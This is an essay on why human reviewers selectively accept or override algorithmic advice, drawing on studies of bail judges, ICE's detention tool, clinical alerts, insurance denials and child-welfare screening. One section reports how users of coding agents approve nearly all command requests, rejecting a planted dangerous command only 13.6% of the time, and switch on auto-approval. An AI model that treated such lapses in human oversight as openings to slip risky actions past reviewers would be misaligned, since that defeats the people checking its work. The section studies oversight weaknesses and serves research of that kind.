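Around 55% of participants skipped the explanation, but the stake accounts for a difference of only about 10 points, so most of the skipping had other causes. The stake was also tiny. A loan officer whose salary depends on repayment would gain more from ignoring an explanation, but she also risks more if a regulator finds that she approved discriminatory decisions, so the effect on professionals could be larger or smaller.

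In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when they had no uncomfortable truth to avoid. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled "high risk", possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason, and then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

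This news should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants now knew that the gap was harmless, so they could discount the AI's warning if it was based on the gap, but should still take it seriously if it was based on something else. They could learn which was true only from the explanation. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. The amount rose only when Chan guided participants through the reasoning, and the increase was 23.7%.

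A reviewer who never opens the AI's explanations may not understand why they would help. Her behaviour suggests a motive only if she opens them less often when they might go against her interests.

Chan's loan officers also show that reviewers can be selective before they see any unwelcome evidence. In most of the experiments on prior beliefs, people saw advice they disliked and discounted it. The loan officers accepted advice that suited them and avoided information that might have changed their minds. An observer who saw only their decisions might mistake this for automation bias, because the officers seem to follow the AI without asking why.

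### How a recommendation changes the blame

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that when bail judges and lenders make mistakes, only the lenient ones are visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, nobody can find out. A judge who wants to avoid blame will therefore be harsher than the risk alone justifies.

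Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses a simple model to show how advice could change this. The judge chooses between requiring money for release, which may keep the defendant in jail, and letting him go without payment. In the model, she requires money if

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance that he stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing him

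Suppose that anyone who has to pay for release will stay in jail, and that the judge loses 10 points of reputation for each person she jails. If she releases someone and he causes trouble, she loses 50 points. She will release defendants whose risk of causing trouble is below 20%, because 20% of 50 is 10. These numbers are invented, as are the effects of advice in the table below.

| Advice | Blame if a released defendant causes trouble | Judge releases if the risk is below |
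|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20% |
| Release | 25 | 40% |
| Detain | 100 | 10% |

Advice to release a defendant lets the judge blame somebody else if the outcome is bad. Advice to detain makes release harder to defend, because the judge would have ignored a warning. Without advice, the judge jails a defendant with a 30% risk and frees one with a 15% risk. Advice to release the first or detain the second reverses the decision, although the judge's opinion of each defendant stays the same.

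### Kentucky judges and lenient recommendations

Recommendations usually come with new predictions, so it is hard to tell whether judges respond to the information or to the protection a recommendation gives them. Albright found a case where the recommendation came separately from the predictions. Before the 2011 Kentucky reform described earlier, judges could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The new law added a recommendation that everyone rated low or moderate be released without payment. The algorithm calculated risk as before, and high-risk defendants received no recommendation.

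The recommendation followed directly from a rating judges already had, so it should have changed nothing if recommendations only told judges about risk. Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% compared with those for high-risk defendants. She also compared defendants just below the cut-off for a high rating with similar defendants just above it, who received no recommendation, and found an increase of about 40%.

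These estimates may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had been optional, and some judges may have responded to ratings they used to ignore. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, based on the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendations themselves raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the cut-off for high risk. That is a relative increase, for example from 30 to about 40 lenient decisions per hundred.

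Another check supports the same conclusion. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge would hardly need an algorithm to see that these defendants were low risk.

The effect looks larger than the slight rise Stevenson found after the same reform. This may be partly because Albright used high-risk defendants as a comparison group and left out offences for which the law directed police to stop making arrests.

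Albright rightly describes her results as "consistent with" the idea that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. The study shows that judges responded to something other than a new prediction, but it did not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect what the legislature had passed. They may also have learned from it how much risk the state was willing to accept, which is legitimate. They had to give a reason to override it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

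Her evidence about blame itself is anecdotal. After attempts at bail reform in New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. These stories make it plausible that officials think about blame. A stronger test would compare judges at risk of losing their jobs with judges who are not.

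Even if Kentucky's judges were protecting themselves, the recommendations may have improved their decisions. Fear of blame had presumably made the judges harsher than legislators intended, and some protection from blame for lenient decisions could partly offset that.

### Judges facing re-election

Elections temporarily increase judges' stake in their decisions, on dates the judges don't choose. In the election study mentioned earlier, Angelova and colleagues found that judges in competitive partisan elections followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

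The most informative result is that the judges returned to normal just after the election. If they had learned to trust the algorithm, they would have kept following it, and a rise in dangerous defendants would be unlikely to end at that moment. The judges' interest in keeping their jobs explains the timing much better. The study is therefore stronger evidence than Albright's that reviewers' own stake affects their decisions.

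It is weaker evidence about advice, because a judge who becomes harsher before an election will agree with more recommendations to detain even if she never reads them. Testing whether the advice mattered would require comparing defendants just above the cut-off for a detention recommendation with similar defendants just below it. If judges became harsher towards both groups equally, the recommendation had no influence. If they became harsher mainly towards those above the cut-off, they were probably either using the advice as protection or afraid of being caught ignoring it.

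Judges overrode the algorithm less often, but misconduct barely changed, and the researchers concluded that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. An administrator might have expected misconduct to fall, because most judges in the earlier study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### The US immigration detention tool

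An organisation that dislikes an AI's advice can also change the system that produces it, as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did several times with its Risk Classification Assessment.

ICE began using the tool in 2012 to help decide whether to detain people while it tried to deport them. The tool rated each person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, and recommended detention, release, release on bond, or a decision by a supervisor. Officers and supervisors could override it. Koulish and Evans write in *Punishing with Impunity* (2022) that the tool was supposed to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk.

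ICE officers were much more likely to follow their risk assessment tool when it recommended detention than when it recommended release. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that, while the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Koulish and Calvo (2019) found a similar difference in *The Human Factor*, which covered 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. Under an early version of the tool, officers objected in about 33% of the cases it rated a low security risk and 18–20% of those it rated high. Under a later version, they objected in 18–20% of low-risk cases and fewer than 2% of high-risk ones.

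We would expect this if officers were afraid of releasing the wrong person. But it doesn't prove selective adherence, because the tool's low ratings may have been wrong more often than its high ones. The law also requires ICE to detain some groups of people, and officers could hardly override the tool in those cases. That can't explain everything, because more than half of the people ICE detained in New York in 2018 were not subject to mandatory detention.

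Politics may also have played a part. In the months before the 2016 presidential election, officers' objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the tool had not changed. The rate rose in low-risk cases but not in high-risk ones. On 26 September, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised tougher enforcement. Officers objected in an average of 26% of low-risk cases in the weeks around that date, but in 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that.

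Koulish and Calvo take this as evidence that political events made officers more punitive. The daily figures are striking, but two days of decisions can easily contain an unusual mix of cases. In their statistical model, the endorsement accounts for a much smaller change of about 4.6 percentage points, and that estimate is only just statistically significant. Whether this counts as a stake is also debatable, because the officers were not standing for election and may have been expressing their views about immigration policy, with no thought of blame or personal gain.

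### Changing the tool to match the decisions

ICE's managers responded to the overrides by adjusting the tool. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the tool's scoring rules and internal documents through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that it was changing the scores to bring them closer to the decisions staff were making. It expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result.

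The new rules treated drug possession as a more serious offence and lowered the number of points needed for a medium or high rating. Instead of recommending release for someone with a single charge of drug possession in the past five years, the tool would leave the decision to a supervisor or recommend detention with the option of a bond. Supervisors had often detained such people anyway, but they no longer had to override the tool's recommendation and explain why.

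Experienced users who keep disagreeing with a tool may have noticed something it misses. Adjusting the tool to match them can be sensible, but it requires evidence that they were right, for instance that people with these low ratings had gone on to commit crimes after their release. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the changes and received nothing that showed where the scoring came from. They conclude that ICE based the changes on supervisors' habits. Not every change was punitive, though. The 2014 rules treated petty theft and illegal re-entry as less serious than before, and a 2015 revision did the same for most traffic offences.

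The 2015 revision also tied the tool more closely to the government's enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. The tool no longer took past absconding into account or recommended bonds.

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment tool. From then on, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it had made the change to fit an executive order on immigration enforcement, which called for an end to "catch and release".

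Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. President Trump had signed the order months earlier, so the order alone would not explain a sudden drop in June. The change to the tool is a better explanation, although ICE altered the flight-risk scores at the same time and Hausman could not separate the two effects.

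If officers had been relying on their own judgement, they could have kept releasing the same people by overriding the tool, but they did so only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse these overrides, which gave officers another reason not to override the tool.

*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) shows more of what happened to people whom the tool rated as low risk on both counts. It uses figures from ICE's New York office that Hausman prepared for a court case.

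| Year | Low-risk cases | Tool recommended release | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 61% | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0% | 96% |

In his declaration, Hausman attributes the rise in detention to the changes in the tool's recommendations. The yearly figures suggest that these changes explain only part of it. Between 2014 and 2015, the share of low-risk people in detention more than doubled, while the tool recommended release for them almost as often as before. In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people before it lost the ability to. ICE released or set a bond for only 36 low-risk people in the whole year, so it must have detained at least three-quarters of those 148 against the tool's advice.

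In 2013, the New York office was more lenient than the tool, detaining 66 low-risk people when the tool recommended detaining 95. So whatever later led staff to reject lenient advice was not a permanent feature of the job.

In 2018, the tool recommended detention for 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the other 144 to supervisors. ICE detained at least 139 of those 144. The tool had not advised supervisors to detain them, but supervisors also had no recommendation to point to if they released someone who then disappeared or committed a crime. Their decisions fit Albright's account of blame, but they fit obedience equally well. The government had made clear that it wanted fewer releases, and supervisors carrying out that policy would have produced the same figures.

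## When one answer means less work than the other

A reviewer whose pay and reputation don't depend on the answer may still prefer the answer that takes less work. Accepting a recommendation may take a single click, while overriding it means writing an explanation, finding the right figure or arguing with a supervisor. In other jobs, following the advice takes more work than ignoring it. The reviewer has to do the extra work straight away, whichever answer turns out to be right. She may therefore accept the easier answer on weaker evidence than she would demand for the other, even if she doesn't care which one is true.

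### The effort threshold

A reviewer who counts her own effort will override the AI only if the expected benefit of correcting an error exceeds the extra effort. The expected benefit must allow for the chance that the AI was right, in which case the override creates an error:

(chance the AI is wrong × benefit of correcting it) − (chance the AI is right × harm of a wrongful override) > extra effort of overriding

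Suppose a reviewer would spend up to 20 minutes to get a case right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Extra work | She overrides if the chance that the AI is wrong is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A 4-minute form to override | 60% |
| A 10-minute correction to override | 75% |
| A 4-minute form to accept | 40% |
| A 10-minute task to accept | 25% |

If the reviewer thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI is wrong, she overrides it when both answers take the same work, but accepts its advice when an override requires the four-minute form, even though her opinion of the case is the same. If overriding took 20 minutes, she would accept the advice even if she knew it was wrong, so she would have no reason to check it.

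A reviewer can reasonably weigh effort, since no sensible employer wants staff to spend an hour correcting a trivial mistake. It becomes selective adherence when she gives her own time more weight than the decision deserves, for example if she would spend no more than 20 minutes to save someone from wrongful detention. Time pressure, which made the pathologists rely more on the AI, also makes each minute more valuable, so any difference in work between the two answers matters more.

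When accepting advice takes less work than rejecting it, a reviewer who is saving effort looks just like one with automation bias. Researchers can tell them apart by making acceptance take more work than rejection while keeping the advice equally reliable. A reviewer with automation bias will mostly go on accepting, while one who was saving effort will start to reject advice she would previously have accepted.

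### When people have to correct the AI's mistakes

In their experiment on greenhouse-gas figures, Beck and colleagues tested half of this prediction by making overrides more work. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors. About half the participants, chosen at random, also had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

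The researchers made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI lasted. They also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. Neither made a clear difference. The results below come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

Participants who had to supply the right value missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, as one would expect if the extra work had made them less willing to override the AI. The two changes roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors, which gives the impression that the requirement made the reviewing worse. In ordinary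 use, where most suggestions are correct, the fall in needless corrections might outweigh the extra missed errors.

Saving effort may not be the only reason for the change. People who have to enter the right value must look for it, and may discover that the AI was right. Others may be sure that a figure is wrong but accept it because they can't work out the right one. Accepting never took more work than rejecting in this experiment, so it can't show whether the same people would have rejected more advice if rejecting had been easier than accepting.

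Attitudes to AI were more clearly linked to accuracy. Sceptics were still more accurate after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, although they also rejected more correct figures. The six questions about attitudes came a week before the task, and only 1,230 participants answered them. In terms of the threshold, an attitude to AI changes how likely a reviewer thinks an error is, while a form changes how much work it takes to act on that suspicion. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, however, so people who distrust AI may just be more careful in general.

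Knowledge seems to have mattered more than either. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the accounting rules.

### The Home Office's one-sided form

Immigration caseworkers in the UK face a similar imbalance with the Home Office tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies fixed rules to people's records, without machine learning, and recommends enforcement steps, including some that prepare for removal from the UK. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the imbalance using the tool's training documents. Caseworkers who reject a recommendation must enter an explanation and make sure the tool doesn't take in the case again for the same recommendation, but they don't have to explain why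 they accept one.

Caseworkers also have longer to change their minds about a rejection than about an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The group argues that these features discourage proper scrutiny. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either.

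The training documents show how much work each answer takes, but not how caseworkers respond. A required explanation can be a small burden, as it was for Kentucky's judges, who needed only a few words to override a recommendation. It also has a legitimate purpose, since managers can use the explanations to find faults in the tool. Showing that the form affects decisions would require comparing rejection rates with and without it.

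### Alerts that ask doctors to do something

In hospitals and clinics, following the advice often creates work. A doctor who acts on an alert may have to order a test or start a difficult conversation, but she could dismiss it in a second.

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) varied how easily clinicians could ignore such advice. Software in American neurology clinics estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In 596 appointments where this estimate was at least 2%, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window or a small notice in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of appointments with the pop-up and 4% with the notice.

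The model was the same in both groups, so clinicians who deferred to it whenever they saw its advice should have responded similarly to both displays. But many may never have noticed the smaller display, and the trial can't separate them from those who saw it and didn't act on it. Clinicians who saw the pop-up chose to assess 121 patients but documented an assessment for only 63. This may be because an assessment takes longer than the click needed to agree to one, although some clinicians may have assessed the patient without recording it.

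*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 alerts about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared when a family doctor opened the patient's record and offered ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test, plus an online consultation with a kidney specialist. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, override it with a reason or click "remind me next visit", which required no reason. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and postponed 14.6%. No doctor signed an order for the specialist consultation.

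Samal and colleagues suggest that postponing may have been a way to avoid giving a reason. But if that had been the doctors' main concern, they would presumably have postponed more alerts than they overrode. The most common reasons for overriding were also sensible, such as wanting to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. One doctor complained of not having met the patient yet. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians similarly described dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a record for another reason.

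Doctors dismissed most of the alerts, but many who did so may still have used the advice. Doctors who received alerts took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not receive them. Some probably acted on the advice later, at a more convenient time, so counting only clicks would overstate how often doctors rejected it.

Alerts can also be so unreliable that ignoring them is reasonable. In the trial in *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, doctors overrode or dismissed 83% of 2,677 alerts. According to their records, 46% of the patients either had no confirmed diagnosis of the headache type the alert was for or were already seeing a neurologist. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports about 24 false alerts for every true one from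 a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If checking each alert takes five minutes, staff will spend about two hours for each true alert. That may be worthwhile for a deadly condition, but not if doctors are already treating most of the patients with true alerts.

The high dismissal rates therefore don't show that doctors reject advice because it creates work. To show that, researchers would need to compare equally accurate alerts that require different amounts of work.

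### Approving what coding agents do

AI coding agents write software, run commands and change files. Many ask the user for permission before a step that could do damage. Approving takes a keystroke, while checking first means working out what the command does, and rejecting it delays the job.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one planted request to run a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

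Anthropic published these results while promoting an automatic check to replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Those who had answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

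The same users are much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes before starting work. This is evidence against a general habit of deferring to the AI. Rejecting a plan can save a user from having to undo hours of unwanted work, while studying a routine command usually gains her nothing. But plans probably also give users more to object to, so the comparison does not control for the quality of the advice.

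*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found a similar contrast within individuals. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who did not. The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one type of action this way, and some types may need little attention. Still, the survey suggests that a developer's care varies with what is being reviewed, and that someone who reviews code strictly may approve commands with little scrutiny.

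Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a short command to run a script doesn't show the script's contents, so the user would have to open the script and read it.

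Switching off the requests can be a reasonable choice. Suppose reading a request properly takes 15 seconds and one in 2,000 would cause an accident. A user would have to read for more than eight hours to prevent one accident. That is a poor use of time if the accident would destroy an hour's work, but a good one if it would wipe a company's customer database. The user has to decide whether to switch off the requests before knowing which kind of accident it would be.

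Reviewers may also become less demanding with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

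Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents for good reason would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. This argument is weak because reviewers comment mainly on things that need fixing, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly and that the agents may have improved.

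It is also hard to tell who benefits from quick approvals. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. A developer on a deadline who does this saves herself effort, but she also works at the speed her employer wants. She might approve a command because she is tired, because she is doing what her employer expects, or because she has good reason to think it is safe.

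### Denying insurance claims in seconds

The American health insurer Cigna made it cheaper to reject small claims than to pay them. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, such a rejection could previously cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim. Paying small claims had therefore been cheaper.

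Cigna then introduced a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one the company accepts for the treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor described handling 50 claims in ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 2,000 hours at one minute each.

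Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost treatments. The company added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't keep anyone from getting care. Whatever the software is called, the doctors were in the same position as someone approving an AI's recommendations. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules, and the speed of the reviews doesn't show how many were wrong.

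A nerve test that Cigna had been paying for without review shows the effect of the lower cost most clearly. In 2014, the company estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went ahead. The estimated saving was roughly $135 per denial, less than the old process could cost.

It is much less clear why individual doctors signed. Denying in bulk saved them effort, but it also saved their employer money, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. A follow-up article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, describes Cigna dashboards that allowed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. One doctor recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well in that time.

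The easier answer was also the one the company wanted, so the doctors' decisions can't show whether effort or the company's wishes mattered more. The kidney-disease alerts are more useful here because the clinics had installed them to get doctors to act, and the doctors still dismissed most of them. At an insurer, a fair test would make denial quicker for some claims and payment quicker for others of equal merit. Doctors who were mainly saving effort would choose the quicker answer even when it cost the company money.

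## The reasons reviewers give for accepting or overriding

Reviewers who override an AI because of a first impression, a stereotype, a stake in the outcome or the work involved can usually give a more respectable reason. A caseworker may object that a risk score relies on old records or leaves out something she knows about the family. If she had already made up her mind for other reasons, her objection is a rationalisation. It still looks like good oversight on paper, because a careful reviewer who had found a real flaw in the score would write the same thing.

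### Criteria that change to suit the candidate

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports this behaviour in six studies of job and college applications that involved no AI. Participants exaggerated the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which let them decide by gender or race while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves. The studies covered people who favoured their own group and people who favoured a different one, so the behaviour does not depend on hostility to outsiders.

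Uhlmann and Cohen reported similar results in 2005. In one experiment, participants assessed a man or a woman for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants tended to consider a qualification more important for the job when a man had it, though they did not credit the men with better qualifications. In a later experiment, the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

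An invented example shows how swapping the qualifications exposes the bias. Suppose 100 people choose between an experienced man and a well-educated woman, and 70 choose the man because of his experience. Another 100 choose between a well-educated man and an experienced woman, and 70 choose the man because of his education. Everyone has given a sensible reason, but 70% of the first group put experience first and only 30% of the second group did. At least 40% of people must therefore be changing their criteria to suit the candidate. The experiment can't show who they are, because some of those who chose the experienced man would have put experience first anyway.

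These people may believe the reasons they give. There is no fixed scale for comparing experience with education, so someone can weight them to favor the candidate she already prefers and then feel that the weights led to her choice. Reviewers can easily justify overriding an AI score this way, because a score that combines hundreds of facts will always give some of them more or less weight than the reviewer would. A manager who asks reviewers why they overrode an AI may therefore get sincere answers that don't explain the decisions.

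### Checking whether a reason is consistent

Researchers usually can't change the facts of a real case, but they can ask whether the reviewer applies the same reason when the AI agrees with her, because a flaw in a score is there whether or not she likes the score.

| Objection to an unwelcome score | Welcome scores with the same flaw | What a consistent reviewer would do |
|---|---|---|
| It is high only because of old records | High scores for other families with equally old records | Give those scores little weight too |
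| It is low only because the family has no records | Low scores for other families without records | Take no reassurance from them |
| It counts a father who is in jail | High scores for other families with an absent parent | Check who sees the child before relying on the score |

The same applies to the general objection that a score is nearly useless. Suppose a caseworker thinks that 60% of children who need an investigation get a high score, as do 50% of those who don't. She is 80% sure that a particular child doesn't need an investigation. By Bayes' rule, a high score should lower her confidence to 77%, and a low score should raise it only to 83%. If she ignores the high score but would treat a low one as proof that she was right, she is not acting on her own opinion of the tool.

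If a caseworker does not criticise a score that agrees with her, that is only weak evidence of bias. She has little practical reason to criticise it if she would make the same decision without it. The evidence of bias is stronger if the score makes her much more confident, or if she skips a check she would otherwise have made.

### Child welfare meetings in Colorado

Most research on reviewers' reasons relies on what they remember or choose to tell an interviewer. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed what workers said while deciding. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected child maltreatment. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, then either assigned it for investigation or screened it out (took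 no further action).

The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. It was based on 460 pieces of information about matters such as earlier contact with child welfare services and public benefits, but not on the report the team was discussing. Workers were supposed to make their own assessment first, then open the score and consider it.

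Workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. One team was unsure about a complicated case and found its score of 8 no help. A worker in another case called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Giving middle scores less weight was partly reasonable, because predicted risk differed little between them. But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, so the 8 was mild evidence of low risk. The screen also showed the predicted percentages, but workers discussed only the scores.

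These workers mostly dismissed middling scores, which is a point in their favour. Someone who just wanted support for a decision could have counted a 12 as high or low to suit herself.

When a score contradicted their assessment, workers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. Eiermann and colleagues sorted their objections into three kinds:

- **Too much history.** One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns on record were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a worker thought a score would miss a parent's recent drinking after a divorce.
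- **Too much weight on particular risks.** Workers suspected that alcohol had inflated the score of a family in which, according to the report, the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- **Missing context.** Workers justified four decisions to screen out by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor. In another case, they thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

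Many of these objections are plausible, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker question a score that matched the team's assessment. Workers said that such a score "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and moved on. The tool left out the current report in every case, so the objection about missing context applied equally to the scores that workers welcomed.

This counts only mildly against the workers, because they had reached a view before opening the score, and criticising a score that matched their view would rarely have changed the outcome. The main danger is that the team and the tool miss the same thing. If a family has no records and the report against it is vague, the score may be low and the team may quickly dismiss the report, but neither is good evidence that the child is safe.

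The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely made workers reconsider. But the estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation suggests that the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. Workers also seem to have been judging something different from the tool, rather than just being stubborn, which fits their complaint that it overemphasised the past. They read each family's history themselves, so if they had weighed it as the tool did, high-scoring families would have faced more investigations even if nobody had opened the score.

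Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. Both times, a high score led the team to take further action on a report it had meant to screen out. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker argued that the team should take the uncertainty seriously, since nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The evidence had the same gaps when the team meant to screen out the report, but now they became a reason to investigate. The worker's argument could be a rationalisation for following the score, but it could also be sound, because ambiguous injuries are more worrying in a child already at high risk.

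The researchers found no sign that workers opposed the tool on principle or saw it as a threat to their authority. Workers opened the scores as the procedure required and objected to individual scores. Someone who opposed scoring families on principle would have objected to welcome scores too. However, the study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. Their attitudes may have changed as they gained experience with the tool.

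### When the score really does lack context

Some reviewers have private information that justifies an override. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years.

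The workers gave some good reasons for overriding the tool. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because it included the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a dispute, and each report could raise the score even if the child was in no danger. Workers had spoken to the people involved and could judge why they were calling, while the tool counted only broad categories of allegation.

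Workers also used context to reject low scores. They sent one low-scoring case for investigation because of worrying details about a relative the tool had no data on, who was visiting the child. Reasons like these are more convincing than a general complaint about missing context, because they include a fact that someone else can check and an explanation of why it matters. They don't fully pass the consistency test, since Kawakami and colleagues did not measure how often workers looked for such facts when they agreed with the score. A worker who looks into the father's whereabouts only when she wants to screen a case out is being selective, even though the reasons she finds are true.

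Another way to judge the workers is by whether they override the scores that are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) studied hotline decisions made when the tool had misestimated scores. According to Kawakami and colleagues, a 2020 analysis found that the Allegheny workers could reliably detect and override mistaken recommendations. That finding is the best evidence for the favourable reading of their overrides, because it does not depend on the reasons they gave.

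Reviewers who override wrong scores more often than right ones may still be doing some rationalising. Suppose a worker ignores the tool and always follows her own judgement. If her judgement is reasonably good, she will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, and will appear to be detecting errors. Her overrides would protect families from a faulty tool, but she might have invented her explanations of what was wrong with each score.

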